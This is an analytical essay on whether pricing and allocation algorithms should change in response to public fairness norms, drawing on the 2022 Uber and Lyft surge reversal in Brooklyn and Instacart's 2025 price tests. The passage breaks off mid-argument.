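# Should deployed algorithms adapt to public ideas of fairness, and who should govern the change?

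## What it means for an algorithm to follow a public norm

Companies and public bodies use pricing algorithms to set what buyers pay, based on data about demand, supply or the buyer. They use allocation algorithms to determine who receives a scarce good, such as a hospital bed or a donated kidney, or in what order. In both, the rule is the part of the algorithm that turns inputs into a price or a priority. When people think the results are unfair, they say so in the press, on social media and at public hearings, and sometimes the organisation changes the rule. Some researchers have imagined systems that would make such changes themselves.

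### Two small examples

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, which raises fares when ride requests exceed available drivers. Suppose a trip normally costs $20 and the program multiplies that fare by the ratio of requests to drivers. With 300 requests and 100 drivers, the trip costs $60. An hour later, with 150 of each, it costs $20 again. The fare changed twice under the same rule. Public arguments usually start with a particular fare, but a lasting remedy has to change the rule.

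For allocation, imagine one free intensive-care bed and four patients who need it.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain | Days in the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 25 points | 6 |
| B | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 10 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 14 |
| D | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 2 |

Ranking by best outcome puts A first, ranking by benefit puts B first, and ranking by vulnerability puts C first. Ranking for the shortest average wait puts D first, because D will free the bed soonest. Researchers use all four aims. Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources*, reviewed 75 papers and found that work on healthcare and disaster relief most often ranked people by vulnerability, while work on organ transplants most often ranked them by outcome. Only about a third of the papers considered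 ethical issues in choosing the aim. Even aims that sound alike can favor different patients. A would have better prospects with the bed than any other patient would, but the expected number of survivors among the four is higher if B gets it (2.1 against 1.85).

### Where the moral choices sit

The aim, or objective, is the most visible moral choice in a rule, and there are four others: the inputs, the weights, the limits and the exceptions. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, offer a compact scheme that has room for all of them. They model values as quantities to maximise and norms as constraints that an action either satisfies or violates. Applied to a fare *p*, the scheme might read:

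maximise *w₁* × (riders served) + *w₂* × (drivers' earnings) + *w₃* × (company revenue), provided that *p* lies in the acceptable region.

The objective combines the three quantities. The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* set the trade-offs between them, such as how much extra revenue would make up for one more stranded rider. The acceptable region contains the fares that break no limit, and a fare outside it is ruled out however much revenue it would raise.

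Inputs are the facts that the program may use. If it uses only the route and the local balance of riders and drivers, it will quote the same fare to any two people who request the same trip at the same moment. *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 Consumer Reports investigation, found that Uber's and Lyft's algorithms quote different consumers very different prices for the same rides. A company that uses personal data to vary prices in this way practises surveillance pricing. A critic of the practice may accept the program's objective and the cap, and object only to its inputs.

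A designer can often turn an objective into a constraint. Esnaashari and colleagues describe one hospital model that minimises patients' waiting time, and another that minimises the number of beds while keeping the average wait under a threshold. In the second model, the threshold is a minimum standard, and once the hospital meets it, any further gain goes into saving beds rather than shortening waits.

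Exceptions are necessary because limits can conflict. Suppose a company promises never to charge more than twice the ordinary fare and never to leave a rider waiting more than half an hour. On a night with very few drivers, there may be no fare that keeps both promises. In Sileno and Zurek's terms, the acceptable region is then empty, and someone must have decided beforehand which limit to relax. An emergency cap is a simpler exception, in which the usual surge applies unless a specified event occurs.

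An algorithm follows a public norm when its rule keeps prices or priorities within the bounds that the norm sets. The program doesn't have to understand the norm, and the company doesn't have to agree with it. For example, a company can cap fares in a storm while believing that surge pricing in storms is fair. Sileno and Zurek likewise distinguish following a norm, which is a matter of behaviour, from endorsing it.

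### Complaint, preference, norm, law and principle

Before a company can follow a public norm, it has to know that the norm exists, and several other things can be mistaken for one.

A complaint is the easiest to observe. The *complaint* entry from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, covers "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not", in which the customer of a regulated firm alleges loss, distress or inconvenience. The definition is wide so that firms have to deal with whatever customers bring them. A complaint is therefore evidence only of one person's dissatisfaction, and a thousand complaints may reflect a shared standard or just each customer's wish to pay less.

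Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the common practice of adding up people's preferences and using the total to guide how a system should behave. They object, among other things, that this confuses what a person wants, all things considered, with what that person judges a particular norm to require. Most riders, for example, would prefer a $10 fare to a $20 one without believing that the company wrongs them by charging $20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the affected parties instead negotiate standards suited to each system's role.

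A public norm is a standard of fair treatment that many people hold, expect others to hold, and invoke when they criticise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an account by the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, in which a principle is a norm within a group if a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that the others do. The first condition can hold without the second. In a 1972 study that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Finding out whether a norm exists therefore requires asking people about both their own views and what they think others' views are.

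The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes law from morality by its explicit written rules, its penalties, and the officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties. A legislature can also amend a statute on a given day, whereas the philosopher Ryan Muldoon has argued that nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose. A company can likewise rewrite an algorithm's rule overnight, but the public's sense of what is fair may take years to adjust, or may already have changed.

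The last of the five is a correct moral principle. Philosophers use "morality" in a descriptive sense, for the code that a group actually puts forward, and in a normative sense, for the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. A public norm is morality in the descriptive sense only. Some groups have had norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and most members' acceptance of those norms did not make them right. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz deny that any universal code exists and hold that the only moralities are the actual ones of societies and individuals. But even a relativist has reason to distinguish a public norm from a correct moral principle, because people in public debate often say "most people accept this, and it is wrong," and that claim is clearly meaningful.

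A single fare can involve a complaint, a preference, a public norm, a law and an ethical question. A rider who pays $60 during a flood and posts "disgusting" has complained. She would have preferred to pay $10. There is a public norm if most people in the city believe nobody should charge more because of a disaster, and know that their neighbours believe it too. There may also be a statute against price gouging, which applies only if the flood meets its definition of disaster. Whether the higher fare was wrong remains an open ethical question, since it may have brought out drivers who would otherwise have stayed at home.

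### Applying a norm and revising one

A thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature, but changing that setting is a separate task. Sileno and Zurek similarly distinguish between checking whether conduct complies with a requirement and assessing whether the requirement is still adequate. A ride-hailing company applies a norm when it detects an emergency and switches on a cap that somebody has already decided on. It revises a norm when it concludes, from what people are saying, that they now expect a cap where the rule has none.

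Either can be manual, where a person or body decides on the change and enters it, or automatic, where the system makes the change itself in response to a measured signal. That gives four cases.

| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Applying** | Staff cap fares in an area during a major emergency | Software suspends the surge once enough riders report an emergency (proposed) |
| **Revising** | A company and an attorney general agree on a new emergency cap | Software infers from public debate that people expect a cap, and adds one (imagined) |

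Companies routinely apply such norms manually. Uber says in its account of surge pricing that its team caps the surge in an area when circumstances warrant it, such as during major emergencies that affect public safety. According to Fortune (2022), the company runs a security centre around the clock to flag incidents, and its policy in major emergencies is to cap prices in the affected area immediately. So although Uber capped fares after the Brooklyn subway shooting of April 2022 following a public outcry, it was at least partly applying a norm it had already adopted.

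The clearest example of automatic application is a suggestion from a member of the public. In *Towards the Socio-Algorithmic Construction of Fairness*, Dolata and Schwabe (2023) collected online arguments about the Brooklyn fares. One commenter proposed a checkbox for riders to report a civil emergency. If enough riders ticked it, the surge would drop until someone investigated. Another wanted the program to alert an employee to any unexpected surge, who could then approve or deny it. This second proposal is manual because a person makes the decision, even though software detects the surge. Automation is easier when the trigger is precise. Uber's *Severe Weather Update* (2015) describes a national policy of capping fares whenever a disaster or state of emergency strikes, and a program could read an official declaration as easily as a person could.

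That policy came from a manual revision. Fortune (2014) reported that, after accusations of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to cap its prices in emergencies, and said it planned a similar policy for the whole country. The agreement covered any "abnormal disruption of the market", including severe weather, war and anything that leads the governor to declare an emergency. Schneiderman presented it as applying long-established law to new technology. That was accurate for the state, whose law did not change, but the agreement added a new limit to Uber's rule. Whether an act applies or revises a standard depends on which standard is meant, and here it is the one in the algorithm's rule. The committees that rewrite the rules for ranking transplant patients also revise manually.

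Nobody in these examples has built the automatic reviser. Dolata and Schwabe note that the Brooklyn change was manual and say only that "one could imagine" algorithms that detect dissatisfaction and adapt to the ethical notions emerging in a debate. The nearest thing to a working picture is a simulation by researchers at Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, gave each simulated person an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of that person's values and updates it at every step:

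new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the person's current values

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2 and a person's values stand at 1, an estimate that starts at 0 rises to 0.2 and then 0.36 over two updates, so the assistant lags behind the person. The assistant also pulls the person's values back towards its own estimate, which changes what it is tracking. The simulation contains no prices or public debate, but a fare rule that revises itself would need some version of the same loop, tracking the values of a crowd instead of a single user.

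An algorithm that follows a public norm would also need a way to tell a changed norm from a passing mood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences are unstable over time, and that some of the shifts may be authentic changes in moral reasoning while others may not. A designer must then decide whether to use people's latest answers, their earlier ones or some combination. That is a moral choice, and in an automatic system somebody makes it before the debate it will apply to has begun.

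The difference between applying a norm and revising it is not always clear. If a cap applies in "emergencies", someone has to decide whether a transit strike or a heatwave counts. A few generous readings in a row can widen the norm without anyone having proposed the change. Automatic application carries this risk too, because the threshold in the software (how many ticked boxes, within what distance) determines what counts as an emergency.

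### From an outcome to a changed rule

A revision that starts from public debate passes through six steps:

1. The algorithm produces an outcome, such as a fare or a place in a queue.
2. People react in public.
3. Somebody measures the reaction, whether by a survey, a count of posts or an official's sense of the mood.
4. A person, a body or a program decides what the reaction calls for.
5. The rule changes.
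6. The new rule produces new outcomes, and people react to those.

The Hurricane Sandy case shows how public criticism can change a pricing algorithm. High fares during the 2012 storm brought accusations of gouging, the attorney general took up the criticism, and a 2014 agreement added a cap to the pricing rule. In February 2015, with heavy snow on the way and a state of emergency in Virginia, Uber capped its fares there and warned riders to expect longer waits than usual. People can object to long waits in the snow as they objected to high fares.

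Sometimes a second round of objections undoes a change that the first round brought about. Uber, which has an obvious interest in the story, reports that surge pricing was banned in Las Vegas during the Covid emergency of 2020, and that service became so unreliable that the governor created an exemption for surge fares.

Applying a norm takes fewer steps than revising one. The rule already settles what fairness requires, so the algorithm only has to detect the emergency and switch on the cap. Errors at this stage are usually factual, such as a false alarm or a missed emergency. In a revision, the judgement about what is fair can also be wrong, because people may mistake a loud minority's view for the public's or adopt a norm that the public does hold but that is unjust.

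Any revision therefore raises two questions: whether public debate should change the rule, and who may change it. The candidates include the company that profits from the rule, a regulator, a legislature, a committee of experts and patients, and the software itself. Answering one question does not settle the other. A person might welcome a cap on emergency fares but object to a company's communications team introducing it during an afternoon of bad publicity. Another might accept a legislature's authority over prices but think the public was wrong about surge pricing.

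## Companies that reversed their algorithms after complaints

Uber and Lyft cut their New York fares within hours of public complaints in April 2022. The grocery delivery company Instacart ended its price tests less than two weeks after a critical study in December 2025. No court or legislature ordered either change. Both episodes left a detailed public record, but the companies' motives are less certain than they appear.

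### One morning in Brooklyn

On 12 April 2022, a masked passenger on a Manhattan-bound subway train threw two smoke grenades and fired a handgun 33 times, injuring 29 people. It was the morning rush hour. The transit authority waived fares and ran more trains on some lines, but many commuters turned to Uber and Lyft, and fares rose as much as fivefold, well beyond the area of the attack. Dolata and Schwabe reconstructed the sequence:

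| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:24 | The shooting |
| 10:22 | The first of the three most widely discussed complaints about fares (the others followed at 10:43 and 11:04) |
| 12:18 | Uber's communications manager, Freddi Goldstein, announces a citywide price cap and refunds on her own Twitter account |
| 13:54 | Lyft announces that it has suspended "prime-time pricing", its name for the surge, in the area |
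| 17:26 | Uber's official account reposts Goldstein's statement |

Uber's cap covered the whole city, but the company offered refunds only for "unintended charges in the area during the emergency". Lyft's suspension applied only in the area, and the company promised to adjust fares for "certain riders" who had already paid the surge. Lyft also activated a disaster response programme, which gave discounted rides to 3,000 people who entered a code.

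Neither company said how many riders got money back, or in what form. Goldstein didn't say how high the cap was, and a cap at twice the ordinary fare would still allow a substantial surge. People kept reporting high fares around the city after both announcements. Those fares may have been outside Lyft's area, under Uber's cap, or charged before the changes took effect, but riders had no way to check.

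### What people argued

Dolata and Schwabe also studied the debate that followed. They searched two news databases, Reddit and Twitter for mentions of the shooting together with Uber or Lyft, and kept 56 articles and 2,043 posts and comments, which one coder sorted. Most of the posts passed on news or expressed a feeling, but in 418 statements the writer gave a reason for thinking the surge right or wrong. Writers called the surge justified in 218 of these statements and unjustified in 193. In the other 7 they gave a mixed judgment, separating surge pricing in general from its use that morning.

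The coder identified six issues, with arguments on both sides of each. Some statements contained several arguments, so the counts add up to 479.

| Issue | Justified, because... | Count | Unjustified, because... | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | High fares reflect the market and bring out drivers | 88 | The market logic fails in a crisis | 76 |
| Automation | A program set the fares and nobody intended them | 69 | People design and control the program | 42 |
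| Drivers | Drivers deserve more for entering a dangerous area | 57 | Drivers see little of the money, or it tempts the neediest into danger | 30 |
| Business model | A private company exists to make a profit | 21 | The companies profit at society's expense | 41 |
| Feasibility | Programming for such events is too hard | 17 | Safeguards are possible | 17 |
| Riders' means | Access should depend on ability to pay | 4 | Poorer people lose a service they need | 17 |

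The largest disagreement was partly about facts. One defender of the surge argued that a driver who would not go out for a $20 ride might get out of bed for a $40 one. Critics replied that supply could not grow much. One pointed to a limit on the number of Uber drivers in New York. A former driver recalled that the app suspended people who refused more than two requests in an hour, so a driver heading for a surge zone often had to accept a ride going the other way. If the critics were right, the higher fares rationed rides by wealth without getting anyone home sooner, but if the defenders were right, a cap left some people stranded. The companies hold records of how many drivers came out that morning, which would help settle this.

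The popular defense that an algorithm set the fare automatically may clear a company of deliberately exploiting a shooting, but it is irrelevant to whether the fare was fair or riders should get their money back. People also chose the rule that set the fare, including its lack of a limit for emergencies.

The count covers people who chose to post, wherever they lived, so it doesn't measure opinion among New Yorkers. It also counts statements, so the same person could be counted several times. A post that just said "disgusting" was excluded from the 418 because it gave no reason. If angry opponents of the surge were less likely than its defenders to give reasons, the figures understate the opposition. Dolata and Schwabe acknowledge that the full collection might have pointed in another direction. Even in a random sample of this size, a split of 218 to 193 would be too close to show which side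 had the majority.

### Why Uber and Lyft changed course

There is no evidence that the companies followed majority opinion when they reversed the surge, since slightly more of the people who gave reasons defended it than attacked it. Given the sample, this is not good evidence that the companies went against a majority. Some commenters were also already discussing the refunds, so part of the debate came after the decisions it might seem to explain. Goldstein posted less than two hours after the first widely shared complaint.

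Concern for reputation would explain why the companies responded quickly even though the public was divided. One angry rider with a screenshot of a fivefold fare can do a company more harm than many believers in supply and demand can make up for. Uber's response fits this explanation, since a communications manager made the announcement and the support account pasted her words under individual complaints. Dolata and Schwabe take both companies' replies to public comments as a sign that the comments prompted the change. That is plausible, but a company carrying out an existing plan would probably have announced it through the same people and channels.

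Uber also had a legal reason to act, because it had agreed with New York's attorney general in 2014 to cap fares in emergencies. Some commenters cited the laws against price gouging. But neither company mentioned the law in its Twitter statement, and Uber's agreement does not explain what Lyft did.

Uber's existing emergency policy explains more, since it already called for an immediate cap on fares. But it doesn't explain why Uber didn't announce the cap until 12:18, nearly four hours after the shooting. Public complaints may account for the timing. Lyft's statement opened by thanking people for "making us aware of the situation on the ground". If that was sincere, staff learned from the complaints that there was an emergency and that surge pricing was still on, and the complaints didn't need to change anyone's mind about fairness.

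Most likely, a limit for emergencies already existed, at least at Uber, and public anger hastened its use. Researchers could test this using internal messages from that morning or records of how the companies set fares in similar emergencies that attracted no attention.

### A theory drawn from the case

Dolata and Schwabe base a broader theory on the Brooklyn debate. They start from social constructionism, the view that people create shared meanings, including ideas of fairness, by interacting with one another. They argue that algorithms now play a part in this process, which they call the "socio-algorithmic construction" of fairness.

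The paper describes several ways in which algorithms influence arguments about fairness. The fare a program calculates becomes the reference point for the argument. Beliefs about technology affect what people demand, since someone who thinks no program could recognise a tragedy is more willing to excuse the price. Algorithms also affect whom people side with. No commenter expressed sympathy for the algorithm itself, so people who agreed with its result sometimes defended the company and its right to profit instead. Finally, a company can use a program to apply its own idea of fairness without arguing for it in public. Public anger can, in turn, lead a company to change the program.

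The case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. All the comments were written after the surge, so they can't show whether the fares changed people's ideas of fairness or only prompted people to express ideas they already had. Dolata and Schwabe say that the theory needs more work before it yields claims that evidence could refute. They also infer from the reversal that Uber and Lyft accepted that their algorithms had been unfair. This seems too strong, because they observe elsewhere that neither company admitted it, and a company can refund a charge to end a controversy while still thinking the charge was reasonable.

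### Instacart's price tests

A rider who sees a $100 fare for a $20 trip knows the price is unusual, but a shopper who sees a dozen eggs at $4.79 cannot know that someone else is seeing them at $3.99. Instacart had offered price tests to retailers since 2023, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, but shoppers learned how the tests affected the prices they saw only through an organised study.

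The tests used software from Eversight, a company that Instacart bought in 2022. The software varies an item's price between shoppers so that retailers can learn how buyers respond. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) quotes marketing in which Instacart promised retailers a 1% to 3% rise in sales and assured them that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

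Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, ran the study with Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. In September 2025 they held five tests, covering three Safeway and two Target stores. Volunteers joined four of the tests by video call and met in a conference room in Washington for the fifth. Everyone in a test selected the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to a cart at the same time, and sent in screenshots without buying anything. The researchers excluded delivery costs from the comparison.

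The study had 437 participants, but the researchers based their findings on the 193 submissions that remained after they removed incomplete or incorrect ones. Press accounts differ because they use one number or the other. Groundwork Collaborative's press release *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) gives "more than 400" shoppers, while *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) gives about 200 volunteers.

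About 74% of the items had more than one price, and a few had five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The total for a whole basket varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost some volunteers $114.34 and others $123.93. In a smaller check in November, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers and found similar signs of testing at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

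Two of the study's best-known figures, 7% and $1,200 a year, need qualification. The researchers got about $1,200 by multiplying 7% by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four spends on groceries in a year. But the gap between the lowest and highest totals they list ranges from 4.5% to 8.4% across the five stores, so 7% is close to the full gap between the luckiest and unluckiest shoppers. A household would pay $1,200 more than another only if it was in the expensive group all year and the other was always in the cheap group. If the program reassigned people for each test, most households would pay close to the average over the year.

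The other figure is that 92% of shoppers "paid more" than the lowest price. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart, Different Price*, presented this to a United Nations working group as a general finding, but it comes from the Seattle store alone, and the volunteers there paid nothing. In North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

### Random prices or personal ones?

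If Instacart's program assigned prices at random, rather than using what it knew about shoppers, the prices should have had no relation to a shopper's income, age or habits. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners tested this by comparing average prices between groups defined by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and then used regression models to consider these characteristics together. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. Location is also unlikely to explain why shoppers saw different prices, because the conference-room test, whose participants were all in one place, produced the same pattern of prices as the online tests.

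This agrees with Instacart's account that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. But Gardner and Gedye cite a group of Instacart and Eversight patents that refer to purchase history, age, income and household size. Instacart replied that the patents used "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents are evidence that the companies considered using such data, but they don't show that these tests used it.

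The study's small size is a better reason for caution. With 193 people spread over five tests, and as many as seven price groups in one store, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of income or age. They had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and their volunteers, many of them active members of Consumer Reports, were not representative of the country. The evidence therefore favours random assignment but does not prove it.

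Discounts may have worked differently, since Instacart acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to choose promotional offers. The volunteers also saw crackers at $3.99 with an "original" price of $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the same deal looked better to some people than to others. The study did not establish why the original prices differed.

Critics described Instacart's price tests with varying accuracy. House Oversight Democrats wrote in *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Answers from Instacart CEO Over Pricing* (2025) that Instacart "may be using" surveillance pricing. That went further than the study's results, but it did not assert that Instacart was doing so. Senators referred to a "dynamic pricing strategy" in a letter released by Senator Klobuchar's office (2025). That term usually means prices that move with supply and demand, and Instacart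 denied that its test prices did. But the senators had some excuse, because Instacart's website had advertised Eversight as a way to "continuously drive growth with dynamic pricing". Chuck Schumer accurately objected in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests* that companies could "quietly charge different shoppers different prices".

The label matters when critics propose remedies, because a ban on setting prices with personal data, such as the one Senator Ruben Gallego announced on the day the study appeared, would not cover a test that assigns prices at random. Many shoppers seem to have disliked both practices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports a September 2025 survey of 2,240 American adults. Among those who had used Instacart in the previous year, 72% did not want it to charge users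 different prices "for any reason". The survey measured only what people wanted, but it suggests that their objection did not depend on a mistaken belief about personal data.

### The end of the tests

The study appeared on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress sent letters to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection regulator, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The FTC told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed" by what it had read. On 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. The agency had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information, about the Eversight software (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). On 18 December Instacart settled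 with the FTC for $60 million over advertisements for free delivery and charges for subscriptions, not over the pricing tests.

On 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests. It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" and repeated that they had involved no personal data. Consumer Reports credited its own investigation with the change, Schumer credited his pressure on regulators, and Instacart credited customer feedback. All three probably contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each did.

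Instacart promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices. Retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. Promotions would also continue, and Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could keep testing them on shoppers. Two people who see the same price for a box of cereal can therefore still pay different amounts if only one of them gets a discount.

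Instacart's reversal was slower than those of Uber and Lyft, but it went further:

| | Uber and Lyft, 2022 | Instacart, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 2 hours (Uber) and about 3½ hours (Lyft) from the first widely shared complaint | 13 days from publication of the study |
| Scope | Fares in one city or part of it | All item price tests on the platform |
| Reasons given | An emergency and "unintended charges" | Customers' concerns and expectations |
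| Permanence | A temporary exception to surge pricing | An open-ended promise to stop the tests |
| Redress | Refunds for some riders, and some discounted rides from Lyft | No refunds in the announcement |

Uber and Lyft understandably acted faster than Instacart, since they only had to suspend surge pricing in one place, whereas Instacart had to withdraw a service it offered to retailers. But Uber and Lyft left their ordinary surge rule intact, and Dolata and Schwabe found no sign that either company had taken steps to prevent a repetition.

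Refunds were also simpler for rides than for groceries. A ride company can return the difference between the surge fare and the ordinary fare. When the same eggs have five prices, someone would first have to decide which one was the proper price. In one test, even the volunteer with the cheapest basket saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots. However, Instacart said most customers saw a "standard price", which it could have used as the baseline for refunds.

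### Instacart's pricing in 2026

Instacart appears to have kept its promise, as Grocery Dive still described the tests as stopped in August 2026. Ending them did no visible damage to the business. Instacart (2026) reported that the value of orders in the first quarter was 13% higher than a year earlier. This growth is weak evidence of what the tests had been worth, because only ten retailers had been using them.

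Officials continued to question companies' pricing practices. In January New York's attorney general demanded information about Instacart's pricing agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and complained that the company's disclosures about algorithmic pricing were hard to find. The House Oversight Committee (2026) began an inquiry in March by writing to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies. Under a policy the FTC proposed in August, a company could be breaking the law if it uses personal data to set a price without clearly saying so, when customers would reasonably expect the price not to vary in that way. Like Gallego's bill, the proposal addresses personal data and would not cover random tests.

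Ride-hailing prices drew complaints again, this time over differences between customers on ordinary days, which the emergency measures of 2022 did not address. In July Consumer Reports (2026) sent the FTC a petition with 32,330 signatures, asking it to investigate Uber and Lyft. The organisation had found a median difference of about 42% between the lowest and highest groups of prices, according to Grocery Dive.

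In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices. They had 45 days from receiving the orders to hand over details of their inputs, tools and procedures. James notes that the orders are part of a market study and imply no finding of wrongdoing. The answers could provide direct evidence of the data used to set Instacart's prices, which the volunteers' screenshots could not.

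Instacart may also be sold. Fortune's *An advantage big enough to build a monopoly will not stay consumer-friendly* (2026) reports that its larger rival DoorDash offered $17 billion for the company in October. The companies expect to complete the deal by early 2028 if shareholders and regulators approve it. DoorDash says it will keep Instacart's name and app. Instacart's promise about prices was voluntary, so a new owner could withdraw it unless a law or regulator makes it binding.

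## Whether public opinion should have a say in the rule

Uber, Lyft and Instacart changed course after public criticism, but that does not show that they were right to. The critics may have been wrong about the prices, or right about the prices and wrong about the remedy. Anyone who thinks algorithms should respond to public moral debate needs an argument, and most of the reasons that researchers give fit into this one:

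1. People who are subject to a rule have a claim to some influence over it.
2. The designers of a rule cannot foresee every value that it will affect.
3. People's values change while a system is in use.
4. So the people in charge of a rule should let public debate influence it, even after the system is in use.

All three premises are plausible within limits. The conclusion is vague, though, because "influence" could mean anything from reading complaints to obeying them.

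### The claim to influence

In many automated systems a person supervises the machine, which engineers call having a "human in the loop". The supervisor can correct errors and gives other people someone to hold responsible. Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that this supervision is enough only when everyone affected shares the same goal. A pilot who oversees an autopilot wants to land safely, as do the passengers. But riders, drivers and shareholders want different things from a ride-hailing fare, and appointing an expert to watch the program that sets it does not settle whose interests should prevail.

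Rahwan proposes adding a social contract, which in political philosophy is the agreement among citizens that gives a government its authority. Society would have to agree on how an algorithm trades one value against another, and on who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Governments already make such choices when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent road accidents but also make driving impossible, so regulators look for a balance that the public accepts and adjust it as they learn. Citizens leave the details to others, but they can vote, campaign, answer polls and replace the people in charge. Rahwan wants people to have similar ways to influence any algorithm that governs an important part of their lives, whether a state or a company runs it.

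The comparison with government is weakest where people can easily leave. A citizen must obey a law she dislikes, but a customer who dislikes a café's prices can go to another café, and the owner doesn't have to give her a say in them. The public's claim to influence an algorithm therefore grows with the algorithm's reach and shrinks as alternatives become easier to find. That claim belongs to everyone the rule affects, who may not be the people who post about it. A legislature or a representative panel might satisfy it better than a company that monitors social media.

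### Values that designers miss, and values that change

*Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) uses two cases to show that some values become visible only after people live with a technology. Engineers designed wind turbines mainly for sustainability, and later research found that the noise could harm the health of people living nearby. When a few people began wearing Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer and camera, others felt that it invaded their privacy even when it was not recording.

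That is a good reason to collect complaints, but they are only one source of such information. Van Der Weij and colleagues also recommend prototypes, small trials, focus groups and monitoring throughout a product's life. Some failures also have causes other than a lack of foresight. Uber had agreed to cap emergency fares in New York eight years before the Brooklyn shooting, so its staff had already considered the value behind that morning's complaints.

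Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish five ways in which values can change. Each has a possible counterpart in pricing or allocation.

| Change | Their example | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | A claim to know when one is part of a price experiment |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Health, once researchers had studied turbine noise | Privacy, once shops set prices with personal data |
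| Priorities shift | Car design gives more weight to pedestrians | Equal access comes to matter more than short waits |
| A value changes its meaning | Privacy comes to mean control over data as well as physical space | Equal treatment comes to mean the same price, rather than the same chance of a discount |
| A requirement becomes more specific | European law bans battery cages for hens | "No excessive surge" becomes "no more than twice the ordinary fare" |

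The values at issue have moral reasons behind them, so a shift in survey answers is not enough by itself to justify changing the rule. New information or a new kind of experience can supply a reason, but mere habit cannot. Rahwan points out that technology itself can change what people accept, as smartphones did with privacy.

In *Design for value change*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2018) proposed that designers build systems with three technical features that help them handle changes in values: adaptability, flexibility and robustness. His later paper with Van Der Weij explains these features.

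A system is adaptable if someone can change it. A fare program that stores its emergency cap as a setting is more adaptable than one that engineers would have to rewrite. A system is flexible if people can use it in different ways without changing it, as they can with a manual thermostat. A ride-hailing app would be somewhat flexible if it let each rider choose between paying the surge fare now and waiting for the ordinary fare.

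Robustness, in the sense that matters here, means that a design remains good enough when people rank or interpret their values differently. The designer lists several sets of values, scores each option under each set, and picks the option with the best average. With invented scores out of 10 for three emergency fare rules, the calculation might look like this:

| Rule | If getting people home quickly matters most | If equal access matters most | Average |
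|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped surge | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Surge capped at twice the ordinary fare | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| No surge | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The capped surge wins even though it is not the best option under either set of values. Somebody still has to decide which sets to include and whether they deserve equal weight. But the example exposes a gap in the argument for responsiveness. A company needs a rule that can handle changing values, and a robust rule might do that for years without revision.

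### Four objections

Believing that a price is fair does not make it fair, but people who want the rule to respond to public opinion can defend that view in two ways. First, they can treat widespread judgements as evidence of what is fair, much as a court gives weight to several witnesses who agree. This works only if the judgements are reasonably independent and informed, since a thousand people repeating one viral post are closer to a single witness. Second, they can argue that people who disagree about fairness still need a way to decide, and that a fair procedure can bind the losers without proving them wrong, as when voters accept the many laws they opposed.

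Majorities can also wrong minorities. A city might happily accept a fare rule that leaves one remote district without cars. One protection is to put some rights beyond the majority's reach, and Rahwan includes fundamental rights among the things that society must specify. Another is to ask what everyone affected could agree to, instead of what most people prefer. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate such agreements. They suggest measuring the mutual benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together each person's gain over having no agreement:

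mutual benefit = (gain to person 1) × (gain to person 2) × … × (gain to person N)

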